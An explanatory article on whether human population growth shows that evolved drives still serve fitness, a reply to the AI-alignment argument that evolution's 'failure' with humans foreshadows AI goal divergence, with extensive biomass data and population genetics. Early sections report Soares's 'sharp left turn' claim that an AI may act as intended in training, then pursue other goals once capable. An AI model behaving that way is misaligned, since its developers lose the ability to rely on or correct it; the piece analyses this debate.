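# Human population growth as evidence that evolved motivations still serve fitness

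## What is the argument from human numbers?

The argument from human numbers is a reply to a claim often made in debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The claim is that developers who train an AI system towards a goal should not count on getting a system that has that goal, because natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproduction over millions of years and the result was a species that uses contraceptive pills. People who make this reply point out that more than eight billion humans are alive, and that together they weigh several times as much as all wild mammals. On this view, the drives that selection gave us must still serve reproduction rather well, even though we use contraception.

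### Fitness, and the drives that stand in for it

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in inherited ways and some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. The differences lie in the DNA, where a population carries more than one version of many genes or sites. Biologists call each version an allele. If carriers of one allele leave more surviving offspring than carriers of the alternative, that allele becomes more common in the next generation and may eventually replace the alternative. The process involves no foresight, so when people write that evolution "wants" or "rewards" something, they mean that certain alleles tend to spread.

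Fitness is the measure of this. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual leaves to the next generation, or the expected number of copies that an allele leaves. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by the population's average, and it decides which alleles become more common. Suppose a population has 1,000 copies of some gene, 100 of them allele A and 900 allele B. Each copy of A leaves 1.1 copies on average, and each copy of B leaves exactly 1. The next generation then has 110 copies of A out of 1,010, so A's share has risen from 10% to about 10.9%. In symbols, if $p$ is A's present share, $w_A$ its absolute fitness and $\bar{w}$ the average across the population, its share a generation later is

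$$p' = p \, \frac{w_A}{\bar{w}}$$

An individual's alleles reach the next generation through its relatives' offspring as well as its own, because relatives carry many of the same alleles. In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to count both contributions. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it produces, minus any it owes to other individuals' help, plus its effect on the reproduction of its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness: one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling, an eighth for a cousin. This measures the individual's effect on the spread of its own alleles. A woman who gives up one child of her own so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, since three times one half is more than one. Ryosuke Iritani and Stuart West (2025), in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory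 to model cultural evolution*, call inclusive fitness the most general answer biologists have to the question of what selection leads organisms to maximise. Writers on AI usually say "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF, and mean roughly the same thing.

No ancestral human could have pursued inclusive fitness as such. There was no science of genetics before Gregor Mendel's work in the 1860s, and, as *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* points out, nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before Hamilton. Children want warmth and food years before they can understand what a gene is. Selection instead favoured drives towards more immediate things that went along with reproduction in ancestral conditions, such as sex, food, status and the care of infants. Such a drive is a proxy motivation, meaning that it promoted reproduction without aiming at it. Other animals have proxy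 motivations too, and these can easily misfire, as when a hen raises ducklings because her eggs were swapped for a duck's.

Sex is the clearest human example. For most of history, a strong desire for intercourse led to children without any further planning. A couple on the pill can satisfy the same desire, with as much pleasure, without having a baby. *Thou Art Godshatter* observes that the brain does not check the chances of conception before it delivers the pleasure. Attraction works in a similar way. In an example from *Evolutionary Psychology*, a man in a bar responds to a woman's figure and clear skin, which were signs of fertility in the ancestral environment, even though makeup and a bra produce much of the effect.

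### The claim that humans are a warning

Nate Soares gave the best-known version of the warning in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In this field, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

He starts with apes. They eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They cannot be doing either for the sake of their genes, which they cannot reason about, but an observer would still see behaviour that serves fitness. Then one lineage acquired general reasoning. Its members can now work out which meals and matings would best spread their DNA, but they do not choose on that basis. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their pleasure in good food with calculations of its reproductive value.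 Human abilities carried over into a world of cities and rockets that no ancestor had faced, but the old tie between what people want and what spreads their genes was lost.

Soares expects the same of AI. A system may behave as its developers wish in training, then pursue something else once it is capable enough to act far outside those conditions. He calls that moment the "sharp left turn". He expects it because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, since accurate thinking has a common structure, but nothing comparable draws a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.

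*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that people do want children, often badly. It argues that the love of children is one more proxy. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, whereas people who cared about spreading their genes would pay the banks. People compete far harder for promotions and places at famous universities than they do to donate. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and did not try. Soares and Yudkowsky also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, so that the child stays the same person but never falls ill. They expect that many parents would be delighted. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had already asked whether parents fundamentally care that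 their kids have genomes.

All of this evidence concerns motives. None of it concerns how many humans there are, and that is the gap the reply goes for.

### The reply

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts the comparison between evolution and AI training but argues that Soares misread the result. He writes that if selection is the optimiser, its score is something like the number of copies of human genes. On a scale where a typical great ape species would be expected to score 1, humans score more than 10,000. Population counts support this figure, since there are perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and eight billion humans, or about 27,000 to 80,000 times as many. Cannell concludes that the evolution of human intelligence was an enormous alignment success.

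What would have counted as failure? For Cannell it is extinction: a species that became too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. If that were a common fate, he argues, we might expect to dig up the ruins of earlier civilisations built by clever dinosaurs or elephants, and nobody has. (He grants that we could not have found ourselves in a world where our own ancestors had gone that way.)

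Cannell treats condoms and desserts as details of how human motivation is designed, and he thinks critics who dwell on them overlook how large the human population has grown. He argues that a brain that consciously calculated inclusive fitness would probably have spread genes less effectively than one with many overlapping drives, each of which fails in some people. He also doesn't see contraception as a sudden novelty, since forms of the condom go back at least 5,000 years. Some people do come close to pursuing descendants for their own sake, and he mentions the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines. If the other drives began to fail too often, he says, the genes behind this desire for descendants would become more common.

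Cannell gave the argument a more exact form in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre. $B$ stands for whatever human brains collectively pursue, and $E$ for the score by natural selection's standard. For roughly the last 10,000 years, people have been reshaping the world in the direction of $B$. Nobody was aiming for $E$, yet the world they produced, $W_T$, has a very high $E(W_T)$. Cannell admits that nobody can measure the gap between $B$ and $E$ directly, but he thinks the outcome puts an upper limit on how much harm the gap has done.

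Others have made a more modest version of this reply. A reader's comment on *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* notes that there are over eight billion humans, that we dominate nearly every land ecosystem we haven't set aside as a park, and that we have fished many marine populations to collapse, all despite contraception, pornography, haute cuisine and adoption. The commenter concedes that human motives serve fitness imperfectly and claims only that evolution was "not that far off". *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* similarly says that evolved behaviours do not exactly match what would maximise fitness today, but that in practice they are "still doing a fine job".

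### The premises

These writers do not set the argument out step by step. To get from the census to the drives, it needs something like the following:

1. Humans are exceptionally abundant.
2. Abundance is what natural selection rewards, or at least a fair measure of it.
3. Evolved human motivations caused the abundance.
4. The abundance will last.

If all four hold, evolved human motivations still serve fitness. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

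Premise 1 is a matter of counting, but it is hard to choose what to compare. The human population is startlingly large next to that of chimpanzees, but it may not be next to that of ants, at least by head count. Total weight might be a better measure than number of individuals. The relevant evidence is estimates of population and biomass for other animals, especially other mammals, and of how much of the human lead exists because we have reduced their populations.

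Premise 2 raises questions in population genetics about whether selection tends to increase the size of a population or only the favoured alleles' share of the gene pool, and what happens when an allele gains share while the population shrinks. Cannell regards the exact definition as a quibble because he thinks humans score well on any reasonable one, while TekhneMakre considers it central. It is also unclear whose success is at stake. A species is a very large group whose members are mostly not closely related, so it would take an argument to show that selection acts with any force on the group as a whole.

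The argument depends more on premise 3 than the premise's short wording suggests. Demographic records can show when the population grew, and whether it grew because women had more children or because fewer children died. The premise has direct support if people multiplied by acting on their desire for sex and babies, but it is more debatable if the growth came from drains, vaccines and fertiliser. Fear of death and love of one's children are also evolved drives, and they are surely part of why people build drains. But people also invent things for money or out of curiosity, and populations may grow as a result without anyone having intended it. In the dialogue, TekhneMakre makes a version of this point, arguing that humans build technology for their own reasons, that technology is power, and that a species with more power will for a time have more copies of its DNA, whatever it wants. He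 suggests judging what people are after by what they do once they no longer need the power for something else.

Premise 4 depends on birth rates, on population projections, and on whether the wish for a large family is heritable enough for selection to restore growth where it has stopped. Cannell says humans are on course to be the most successful species ever "if current trends continue". He argues that it is circular to assume humanity's numbers will collapse and then cite the collapse as proof of misalignment, and that the record so far is the only evidence available. TekhneMakre replies that people's present wishes are also evidence, and that he hopes to see the end of the regime in which copies of DNA keep multiplying. Cannell hopes for something similar. In the comments under his own post, he looks forward to an eventual "decoupling" from genes, since the alternative is to keep multiplying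 forever.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

The argument can have either of two conclusions. The first is about a result: humans have not failed by the standard of natural selection. The second is about what produces that result: human motives still track fitness, so people's desires continue to lead them to choices that spread their genes, even when circumstances change and new choices open up.

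A species can be numerous without having desires that suit its circumstances, and the reverse is also possible. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* measures success by total body mass and finds that only cattle beat humans, because humans breed them for food. Since farmers decide how many calves there will be, it would be odd to infer that cows' desires are well suited to life on a modern farm. Conversely, a rare ape in a shrinking forest may have drives that fit its way of life perfectly, and may still be dying out because people are felling the trees.

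Much of the disagreement between Cannell and TekhneMakre is about whether to judge individuals or the species. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell says that if "humans" means individual people, Soares's statement that they do not optimise for fitness is "true but uninteresting". Selection always works through large numbers of individual failures, so he looks at the species instead. TekhneMakre does not dispute that there are eight billion people, but he asks how many descendants a modern person could have by really trying, and observes that hardly anyone tries. He eventually drops the word "misaligned" because, he says, evolution has no goals to be misaligned with. He keeps the point that he thinks Soares needs, which is that a process selected very strongly for one thing and produced a mind that pursues another. That point is compatible with Cannell's view that humans have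 succeeded as a species.

Inferring motives from the score requires a further principle, which another commenter on Cannell's post states. If training rewards X, and the trained system comes to want some Y that is closely correlated with X, the system will keep producing plenty of X. The commenter thinks that humans today meet the very low standard of not failing at fitness altogether, but that whether they will in the future is an open question. He finds the principle plausible for some pairs of X and Y and spectacularly false for others. The danger grows with the system's power, because a powerful system can reach situations where X and Y are no longer correlated, as people did when they gained reliable contraception.

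## How abundant are humans compared with other mammals?

Ecologists measure a species' abundance mainly by counting its members or by estimating its biomass, the combined weight of all of them. Biomass is useful for comparing animals of very different sizes, since a shrew and an elephant each add one to a headcount. The best current figures for mammals come from two studies by Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, and they confirm that humans together weigh several times as much as all wild mammals combined.

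### Weighing the world's mammals

In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimate the total mass of humans at about 390 million tonnes and of livestock at about 630 million. They estimate wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals at about 40 million. Humans therefore weigh more than six times as much as all wild mammals combined, and nearly twenty times as much as wild land mammals. There are about 3 kg of wild land mammal for each person alive.

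Nobody has counted most mammal species. The team found worldwide population estimates for 392 land species, about 6% of the total, nearly all of them on the Red List of threatened species. These include many of the heaviest animals, so they account for more than half of the estimated weight of wild land mammals. For another 4,413 species, the team predicted population density from traits such as body mass, diet and risk of extinction, using a statistical model fitted to data from the 392. They then multiplied each species' density by the area where it lives and its average body weight to estimate its biomass. The team left out about 1,500 more species that scientists know too little about, reasoning that such species tend to be rare.

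The model can be badly wrong about any single species. When the team tested it on species whose numbers they already knew, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about five, or about ten in the version for mammals under 1 kg. The total is more reliable because errors partly cancel over thousands of species and large animals make up most of the weight. The team's 95% confidence intervals are 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals and 20 to 80 million tonnes for marine mammals. Even if both true values are at the top of those ranges, humans weigh more than three times as much as all wild mammals combined.

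Luca Santini and two co-authors objected to the method. They multiplied field measurements of how densely animals live at particular sites by the size of each species' range, and estimated a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer that researchers mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities are too high to apply to a whole range. By Santini's method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1, and there would be ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts think. This seems a good answer, but even if Santini's figure were right, humans, at 390 million tonnes, would still weigh about seven times as much as those 158 species combined.

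### How much of the lead comes from the decline of other animals?

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), the second study led by Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The biomass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, largely because of whaling. A press release from the Weizmann Institute of Science gives 70% as the decline for all wild mammals, but the paper's "more than half" is safer because the nineteenth-century estimates rest on limited data.

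Part of the human lead exists because people have reduced wild mammal populations. If wild mammals still weighed 200 million tonnes, today's humans would outweigh them by about two to one instead of six to one. Today's humans would outweigh the land mammals of 100,000 years ago by only about three to one, based on an estimate of 120 million tonnes reported by Our World in Data. Such figures are less certain than they look, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes the media and campaign groups for largely ignoring the uncertainty. If the ancient herds were bigger than people usually assume, even more of the human lead comes from their disappearance.

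Humans, a single species, now weigh more in total than all wild land mammals did 100,000 years ago, unless the estimate for that period is too low by a factor of more than three.

### Headcount, weight and energy give different winners

The ranking of species depends on whether they are compared by total weight or by headcount. The table below uses weights and headcounts from Greenspoon and colleagues. Missing values are rough estimates based on assumed average weights of 300 kg for cattle, 35 kg for chimpanzees and 30 grams for bats. These averages are lower than adult weights because they include young animals.

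The last column estimates how much energy each population uses at rest. Across mammals, an animal's resting energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its body mass, a regularity that biologists call Kleiber's law. For $N$ animals of average mass $M$, total energy use is then proportional to

$$N M^{3/4} = \frac{NM}{M^{1/4}}$$

Here $NM$ is the biomass. It is divided by $M^{1/4}$ because a tonne of small animals uses more energy than a tonne of large ones.

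| | Individuals | Total weight (million tonnes) | Resting energy use (humans = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats (about 1,200 species) | 60 billion | 1.8 | 3 |
| Humans | 8 billion | 390 | 100 |
| Cattle | 1.4 billion | 420 | 70 |
| White-tailed deer | 45 million | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| African savanna elephants | 500,000 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Chimpanzees | 400,000 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Fin whales | 100,000 | 8 | 0.3 |

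Bats are the most numerous mammals, cattle have the greatest total weight, and humans use the most energy. The ranking of bats is the least certain because there are no good worldwide counts. But given their estimated total weight, bats would outnumber humans unless they averaged more than 200 grams each, and most weigh far less.

The bats are divided among 1,200 species, though, with an average of about 50 million members each on these figures, so humans may well be the most numerous mammal species. The species most likely to outnumber them are small, widespread rodents. Greenspoon and colleagues left the house mouse and the two common rats out of their wild total because species that live at high densities around people are very hard to count. One rat per person would be enough to equal humans in number, but equaling their total weight would take about 160 rats or more than 2,000 mice per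 person, so humans almost certainly outweigh these rodents.

Humans are also more widespread than other great apes. They live on every continent, whereas chimpanzees live only in equatorial Africa, and the Tapanuli orangutan's entire range, about 1,100 square kilometres, is smaller than Greater London. But house mice, rats, dogs and cats have spread almost as widely as humans, mostly by travelling with them.

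Humans are much further ahead on measures that include their technology. Humanity gets about twenty times as much energy from fuel and electricity as from food. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Milo 2025) compares species by how much living weight travels and how far. It estimates that all wild land mammals, wild birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) together move about one-sixth as much as humans do on foot, and one-fortieth as much as humans do by all means. The estimate for wild animals is uncertain by about a factor of three, which is too little to change the result. On these figures, walking is only about 15% of human movement, and vehicles provide most of the rest. Fish, whales and other sea animals move more biomass than any other group of animals.

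Headcount is the most relevant of these measures for an argument about natural selection, because new people carry new copies of human genes and extra body weight does not. The Weizmann Institute of Science says that human biomass has risen by roughly 700% (eightfold) since 1850, but the number of people rose only a little over sixfold, from about 1.25 billion to just under 8 billion. If both figures are right, the average person now weighs about a quarter more. Adults have become taller and heavier, and children make up a smaller share of the population. When a country has fewer babies and more middle-aged adults, its biomass can rise even though its people are leaving fewer descendants.

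### Checking the comparison with apes

Current counts support Cannell's claim that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a status report for CITES, the treaty that regulates trade in endangered wildlife, gives estimates for the four chimpanzee subspecies that total about 330,000 to 460,000. These exclude infants, because surveyors count the nests that apes build to sleep in. Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, also put the total at fewer than 460,000. That makes about 17,000 to 24,000 humans for every chimpanzee. Some sources still give lower estimates, such as the 172,000 to 300,000 in *Human-Borne Pathogens*, which make the ratio higher.

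Western gorillas are about as common as chimpanzees. Surveys found about 362,000 of the main subspecies in 2013, and CITES expected about 316,000 by the end of 2018, or one for every 25,000 people.

The other great apes are far rarer. State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives around 100,000 Bornean orangutans, at least 15,000 to 20,000 bonobos, fewer than 14,000 Sumatran orangutans and fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans. Adding the thousand or so mountain gorillas to the latest range for Grauer's gorilla in the *Abundance Annex* gives perhaps 6,000 to 11,000 eastern gorillas. Bonobos rank fourth in number among the seven non-human species, and there are at least 400,000 people for every known bonobo. If the bonobo is the typical great ape, Cannell's figure is too low by a factor of forty.

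But comparing humans with great apes exaggerates human abundance, because great apes breed slowly, with four to nine years between births, and people have cut their numbers by hunting them and clearing their forests. There were once 1 to 2 million chimpanzees, according to Wessling and colleagues. Eight billion humans is 4,000 to 8,000 times that many, slightly short of Cannell's four orders of magnitude. White-tailed deer are a tougher comparison, because they are about as heavy as people and have the highest biomass of any wild land mammal. Humans outnumber them by about 180 to 1, which is two orders of magnitude instead of four. Humans are exceptionally abundant for a large mammal on any of these comparisons, so the first premise of the argument from human numbers is sound.

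### What cattle show about abundance

Even so, human abundance doesn't prove that evolved drives caused it. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that died out in the seventeenth century. They now weigh about 420 million tonnes in total, more than humans do and about 150 times as much as white-tailed deer. By Cannell's reasoning about people, the drives that cattle inherited from the aurochs must serve their reproduction very well.

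A cow's desire to mate and her care for her young have little to do with how many cattle there are, since farmers breed as many calves as they need to meet the demand for beef and milk. On many dairy farms, the cows conceive by artificial insemination and the farmer takes each calf away soon after birth. Those drives were surely important to her ancestors' success, but a modern dairy herd can grow without them.

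Pigs are a clearer case, because wild boar and domestic pigs are the same species. Domestic pigs weigh about 40 million tonnes in total and wild boar about 1.9 million, a ratio of about twenty to one. The difference is mainly due to people housing domestic pigs, feeding them and protecting them from predators, though breeders have also given sows larger litters. The ratio doesn't show that domestic pigs have drives twenty times better suited to reproduction. Similarly, horse numbers collapsed in industrial countries when tractors and lorries replaced them, even though horses' drive to mate had not weakened.

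The motives of livestock still make some difference to which animals reproduce. Farmers keep animals that eat well and tolerate people, and they don't breed from the ones that attack them. A calm temperament therefore helps a bull's genes to spread, but only because people control the breeding. In the wild, the same temperament might get him killed by wolves.

The abundance of wild animals can also depend on people. White-tailed deer have recovered over the past century to roughly the population they had before Europeans colonised North America, and Greenspoon and colleagues think that deer have probably benefited from the decline of predators such as the grey wolf. Deer counts from 1900 and today would differ greatly, but neither would be much evidence of whether deer have well-adapted drives.

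### Does it matter that humans have no farmer?

Unlike cattle, humans are not bred by another species. People grow their own food, treat their own diseases and raise their own children, so human abundance results from human behaviour. The commenter who brought up cattle under *Evolution Solved Alignment* took this view, so he didn't consider cattle a counterexample to human success.

This reply does establish a real difference between the two cases, because humans still need their drives to reproduce. If people lost all interest in sex and babies, there would soon be very few people, whereas farmers could carry on with artificial insemination if cows lost all interest in bulls.

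Evolved drives can be necessary for population growth without being the cause of an increase, however. Ten thousand years ago, humans had much the same drives as people have now, and they numbered in the millions. The population has since grown about a thousandfold, and a factor that stayed roughly constant can't explain that growth by itself. Farming and, much later, modern medicine made the difference. Humans invented both, but most parents who benefit from a vaccine had no part in developing it. Each family relies mostly on other people's work to keep its children alive, somewhat as cattle rely on farmers.

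Cattle show that human behaviour can multiply a species' DNA without anyone wanting that result. People wanted milk, meat, leather and money, and so made cattle the mammal species with the greatest total mass on Earth. As TekhneMakre suggests, people may have multiplied their own DNA just as incidentally.

Cannell could answer that proxy motivations have always worked this way and that this doesn't count against them. His argument depends on whether these drives reliably lead to reproduction in many kinds of circumstances, or did so only for a few centuries because technology was making it easier to stay alive. The current population size is compatible with both, so records of births and deaths are better evidence.

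## Does natural selection reward total numbers or a larger share of the gene pool?

Natural selection changes the shares of competing alleles in a population's gene pool. The population can grow or shrink while those shares stay the same. The second premise of the argument from human numbers, that selection rewards abundance, therefore depends on how closely allele shares and population size are related.

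### Share and size

The word "fitness" causes part of the difficulty. Orr (2009), in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*, observes that some geneticists seem to find natural selection easier to understand than fitness, partly because people have used the word to mean subtly different things. Absolute fitness determines the size of a population, while relative fitness determines each genotype's share of it.

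The earlier equation for an allele's share, $p$, has a counterpart for the number of individuals, $N$. If $w$ is the allele's absolute fitness and $\bar{w}$ the population's average, then one generation later

$$p' = p \, \frac{w}{\bar{w}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad N' = N \bar{w}$$

If a new food supply doubles everyone's number of surviving offspring, the population becomes twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The allele's new share is $p \times 2w / 2\bar{w}$. The twos cancel, so the share is the same as it would have been without the extra food. In the earlier example, an allele rose from 10% to about 10.9%. Doubling every copy's offspring would give 220 copies of it and 1,800 of the alternative, so its share would still be about 10.9%.

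Multiplying the two equations gives the number of copies of the allele, $N'p' = Npw$. An allele can therefore become more numerous because its share has risen or because the whole population has grown, and we can't tell which from a census.

The difference between total numbers and share of the gene pool is very large for humans. Suppose that five million people were alive 10,000 years ago and that 10% of their copies of some gene were a slightly harmful version. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so there were a million copies of the harmful version. Selection then reduces its share to 1%, which takes a disadvantage of only about 0.6% per generation over 400 generations. Today's eight billion people would carry 160 million copies of the harmful version, 160 times as many as before, even though selection worked against it the whole time.

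In most population genetics models, the population doesn't shrink however low its average fitness falls. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, explain that the standard models assign each genotype a relative fitness, while the modeller sets the population size separately. They consider this a limitation, because a population that reproduces poorly should be more likely to die out. They add that relative fitness has no meaning across populations, so biologists can use it to compare two human alleles but not to compare humans with chimpanzees.

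Conservationists have a practical reason to distinguish a genotype's share of the gene pool from the size of the population. *Seeing the forest for the trees* uses simulations to test a method for predicting from DNA how populations will cope with a changing climate. It warns that changes in allele frequencies can reflect only relative fitness. A new genotype may spread through a population because it does better than the others there, even as the population declines because all of them are doing badly.

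### The Price equation

In 1970, the American theorist George Price published a more general equation that covers any measurable trait. It splits the change in the trait's average into a part due to unequal reproduction and a part due to differences between parents and offspring.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $z_i$ that type's value for the trait, such as height. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the next generation that descends from type $i$, and $z_i'$ the average height of those descendants. The change in average height is then

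$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i = \sum (q_i' - q_i) z_i + \sum q_i' (z_i' - z_i)$$

By definition, $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar{w}$. Substituting this into the sum that contains $(q_i' - q_i)$ turns that sum into a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}}, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}} \, \Delta z\right)$$

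The average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average difference between offspring and their parents, where parents with more offspring count for more. If tall people have more children than short people, the covariance is positive. If children grow taller than their parents because they eat better, that increase belongs to the second term and is not due to selection.

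The trait can also be whether an individual has an allele. *The Price equation program* (2018) scores each individual 1 if it has the allele and 0 if it doesn't. If offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged, the change in the allele's share equals the covariance between having it and relative fitness. In the example above, this covariance is 0.0089, the rise from 10% to 10.89%. Doubling everyone's number of offspring doubles both $w$ and $\bar{w}$, so the covariance is still 0.0089.

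Some biologists see little use in the Price equation. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help. Frank accepts that the equation is true by definition, but he argues that much useful mathematics consists of rewriting a quantity in a form that is easier to reason about. He also grants that, without further assumptions, biologists can't use it to follow a population through many generations. For the present question, it helps that the equation is true by definition, because it therefore holds for any species and any cause of growth. Population size does not appear in it.

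### An allele that spreads while its population shrinks

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, TekhneMakre gave Cannell an example with two alleles. Carriers of allele A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Carriers of allele B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy of B makes the whole species reproduce slightly more. TekhneMakre said that A would take over, even if that drove the species extinct, and B would disappear.

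He gave no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that without A each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, so the population is stable. A gives its carriers 5% more offspring, and the harm it does grows with its share $x$ until, once everyone has it, it cuts everyone's offspring by 20%. A carrier then leaves $1.05 \times (1 - 0.2x)$ offspring and a non-carrier leaves $1 - 0.2x$. The harm is the same for both, so it cancels when we work out A's next share:

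$$x' = \frac{1.05 \, x}{1 + 0.05 \, x}$$

It doesn't cancel in the equation for population size, which is $N' = N (1 + 0.05x)(1 - 0.2x)$.

| Share of A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A takes about 94 generations to go from 1% to 50% and as long again to reach 99%. Once its share passes about 24%, even carriers average fewer than one surviving offspring, so the number of copies of A falls, but its share keeps rising because non-carriers do worse. By the time half the population carries A, the population has lost almost nine-tenths of its members. When nearly everyone carries A, the population shrinks by 16% per generation, halving about every four generations. A population that started at a million would be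 down to its last few individuals before A reached 99%.

B has the same figures in reverse. A population in which everyone had B would grow by 14% per generation, since $0.95 \times 1.2 = 1.14$, so selection would favor B if it rewarded total numbers. But an individual born without B would get the 20% benefit without the 5% loss, and its descendants would gradually replace the rest.

When A first appears as a single copy, it may be lost by chance. Smith and colleagues describe J. B. S. Haldane's result that a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ in a large, stable population has only about a $2s$ chance of escaping early extinction. For A that is about 10%, so about nine times out of ten it would be lost before it did any damage.

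Another commenter told Cannell he would change his mind if he saw a simulation or a convincing argument that B would become common. B loses because its benefit goes to everyone equally. By the reasoning behind inclusive fitness, it could spread if the benefit went mostly to its carriers' brothers and sisters, who are more likely than strangers to carry B. Even then, B would be spreading because its carriers did better on average than non-carriers, and population growth would be a by-product.

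### Hens, sex-ratio distorters and evolutionary suicide

Poultry breeders have seen something like allele A in their hens. When several hens share a cage, one can lay more eggs by pecking the others or driving them from the food, so a breeder who picks the best layer from each cage may be picking the most aggressive hen. In 1996, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, published the results of caging related hens together and choosing which whole families to breed by how well each cage did. In two generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9%, and yearly egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed, largely because more hens survived.

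Muir's results show indirectly how much competition had harmed the flock, because the flock did better once he stopped rewarding competition. B also won in this case, but only because a breeder had arranged for the benefits of a hen's gentleness to go to her relatives.

Sex-ratio distorters can spread without a breeder selecting them. In mammals and many insects, a father's sperm carry either an X chromosome, which produces a daughter, or a Y, which produces a son, normally in equal numbers. Some of these chromosomes disable the sperm that don't carry them. In a population where the usual father has one surviving son and one surviving daughter, a father with a Y chromosome that does this has two sons instead, so the distorting Y doubles its numbers each generation while it is rare. As it spreads, females become scarce, and once every male has it, no more females are born.

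W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that a distorting Y chromosome could extinguish a population. Ten years later, Terrence Lyttle reported that he had built one in fruit flies and used it to wipe out laboratory populations. Just before these populations died out, nearly all of their Y chromosomes were the distorting kind.

Ecologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, this occurs in a wide range of ecological models, but experimenters have given it little attention. In one of the study's models, a predator evolves a broader diet, which lets a competing species establish itself, and the predator then abruptly dies out.

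Evolution leads to extinction in different ways in different models. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, animals evolve rules for choosing where to settle. Their evolution usually makes the population steadier, but in species that can't recover once their numbers fall below some threshold, the rules can evolve until an ordinary bad year takes the population below it. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a tumour in which some cells use nutrients in a fast, wasteful way that releases lactic acid. The tumour grows at first as these cells multiply, but once they make up about 10% of its cells (for one choice of the model's settings), the acid kills cells faster than they can divide.

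A model can show only that evolutionary suicide is possible under its assumptions. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer ran one of the few experiments on it, using *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When these bacteria starve, they gather into a mound, where some survive as spores. Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal bacteria with cheats that got more than their share of the spores, and put the mixtures through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted without doing much harm, some died out while the normal bacteria survived, and some drove the entire population extinct.

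Evidence from nature is weaker, perhaps because a population that has destroyed itself is hard to study. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions several traits that biologists have interpreted as benefiting the individual while making the species more likely to go extinct, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. It is hard to be sure that the trait itself was responsible, since large mammals, for example, also tend to breed slowly and need a lot of land.

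### When growth and selection go together

These cases do not show that selection usually harms populations. An allele that helps its carriers digest their food without harming anyone else becomes more common and raises the population's average fitness. For this reason, many biologists expect adaptation to increase population growth, and they hope that some species will evolve quickly enough to survive a warmer climate.

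How well population growth reflects an allele's success depends on whether the population has room to grow. Imagine an island that can feed 10,000 deer and has only 1,000. A new allele gives its carriers 10% more surviving young. The extra fawns find plenty to eat, so the herd grows faster as the allele spreads, and a count of the deer would give a rough idea of how well the allele was doing. Once the island is full, each extra fawn that survives takes the place of another. The allele keeps spreading at the same rate, but the herd stays at 10,000. The herd would grow again only if the allele let the deer live on less food, or on a plant they couldn't eat before.

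In soft selection, a place produces a fixed number of adults and genotypes compete to be among them. In hard selection, the number of adults depends on how fit the genotypes are. Population size therefore gives some evidence about hard selection but none about soft selection.

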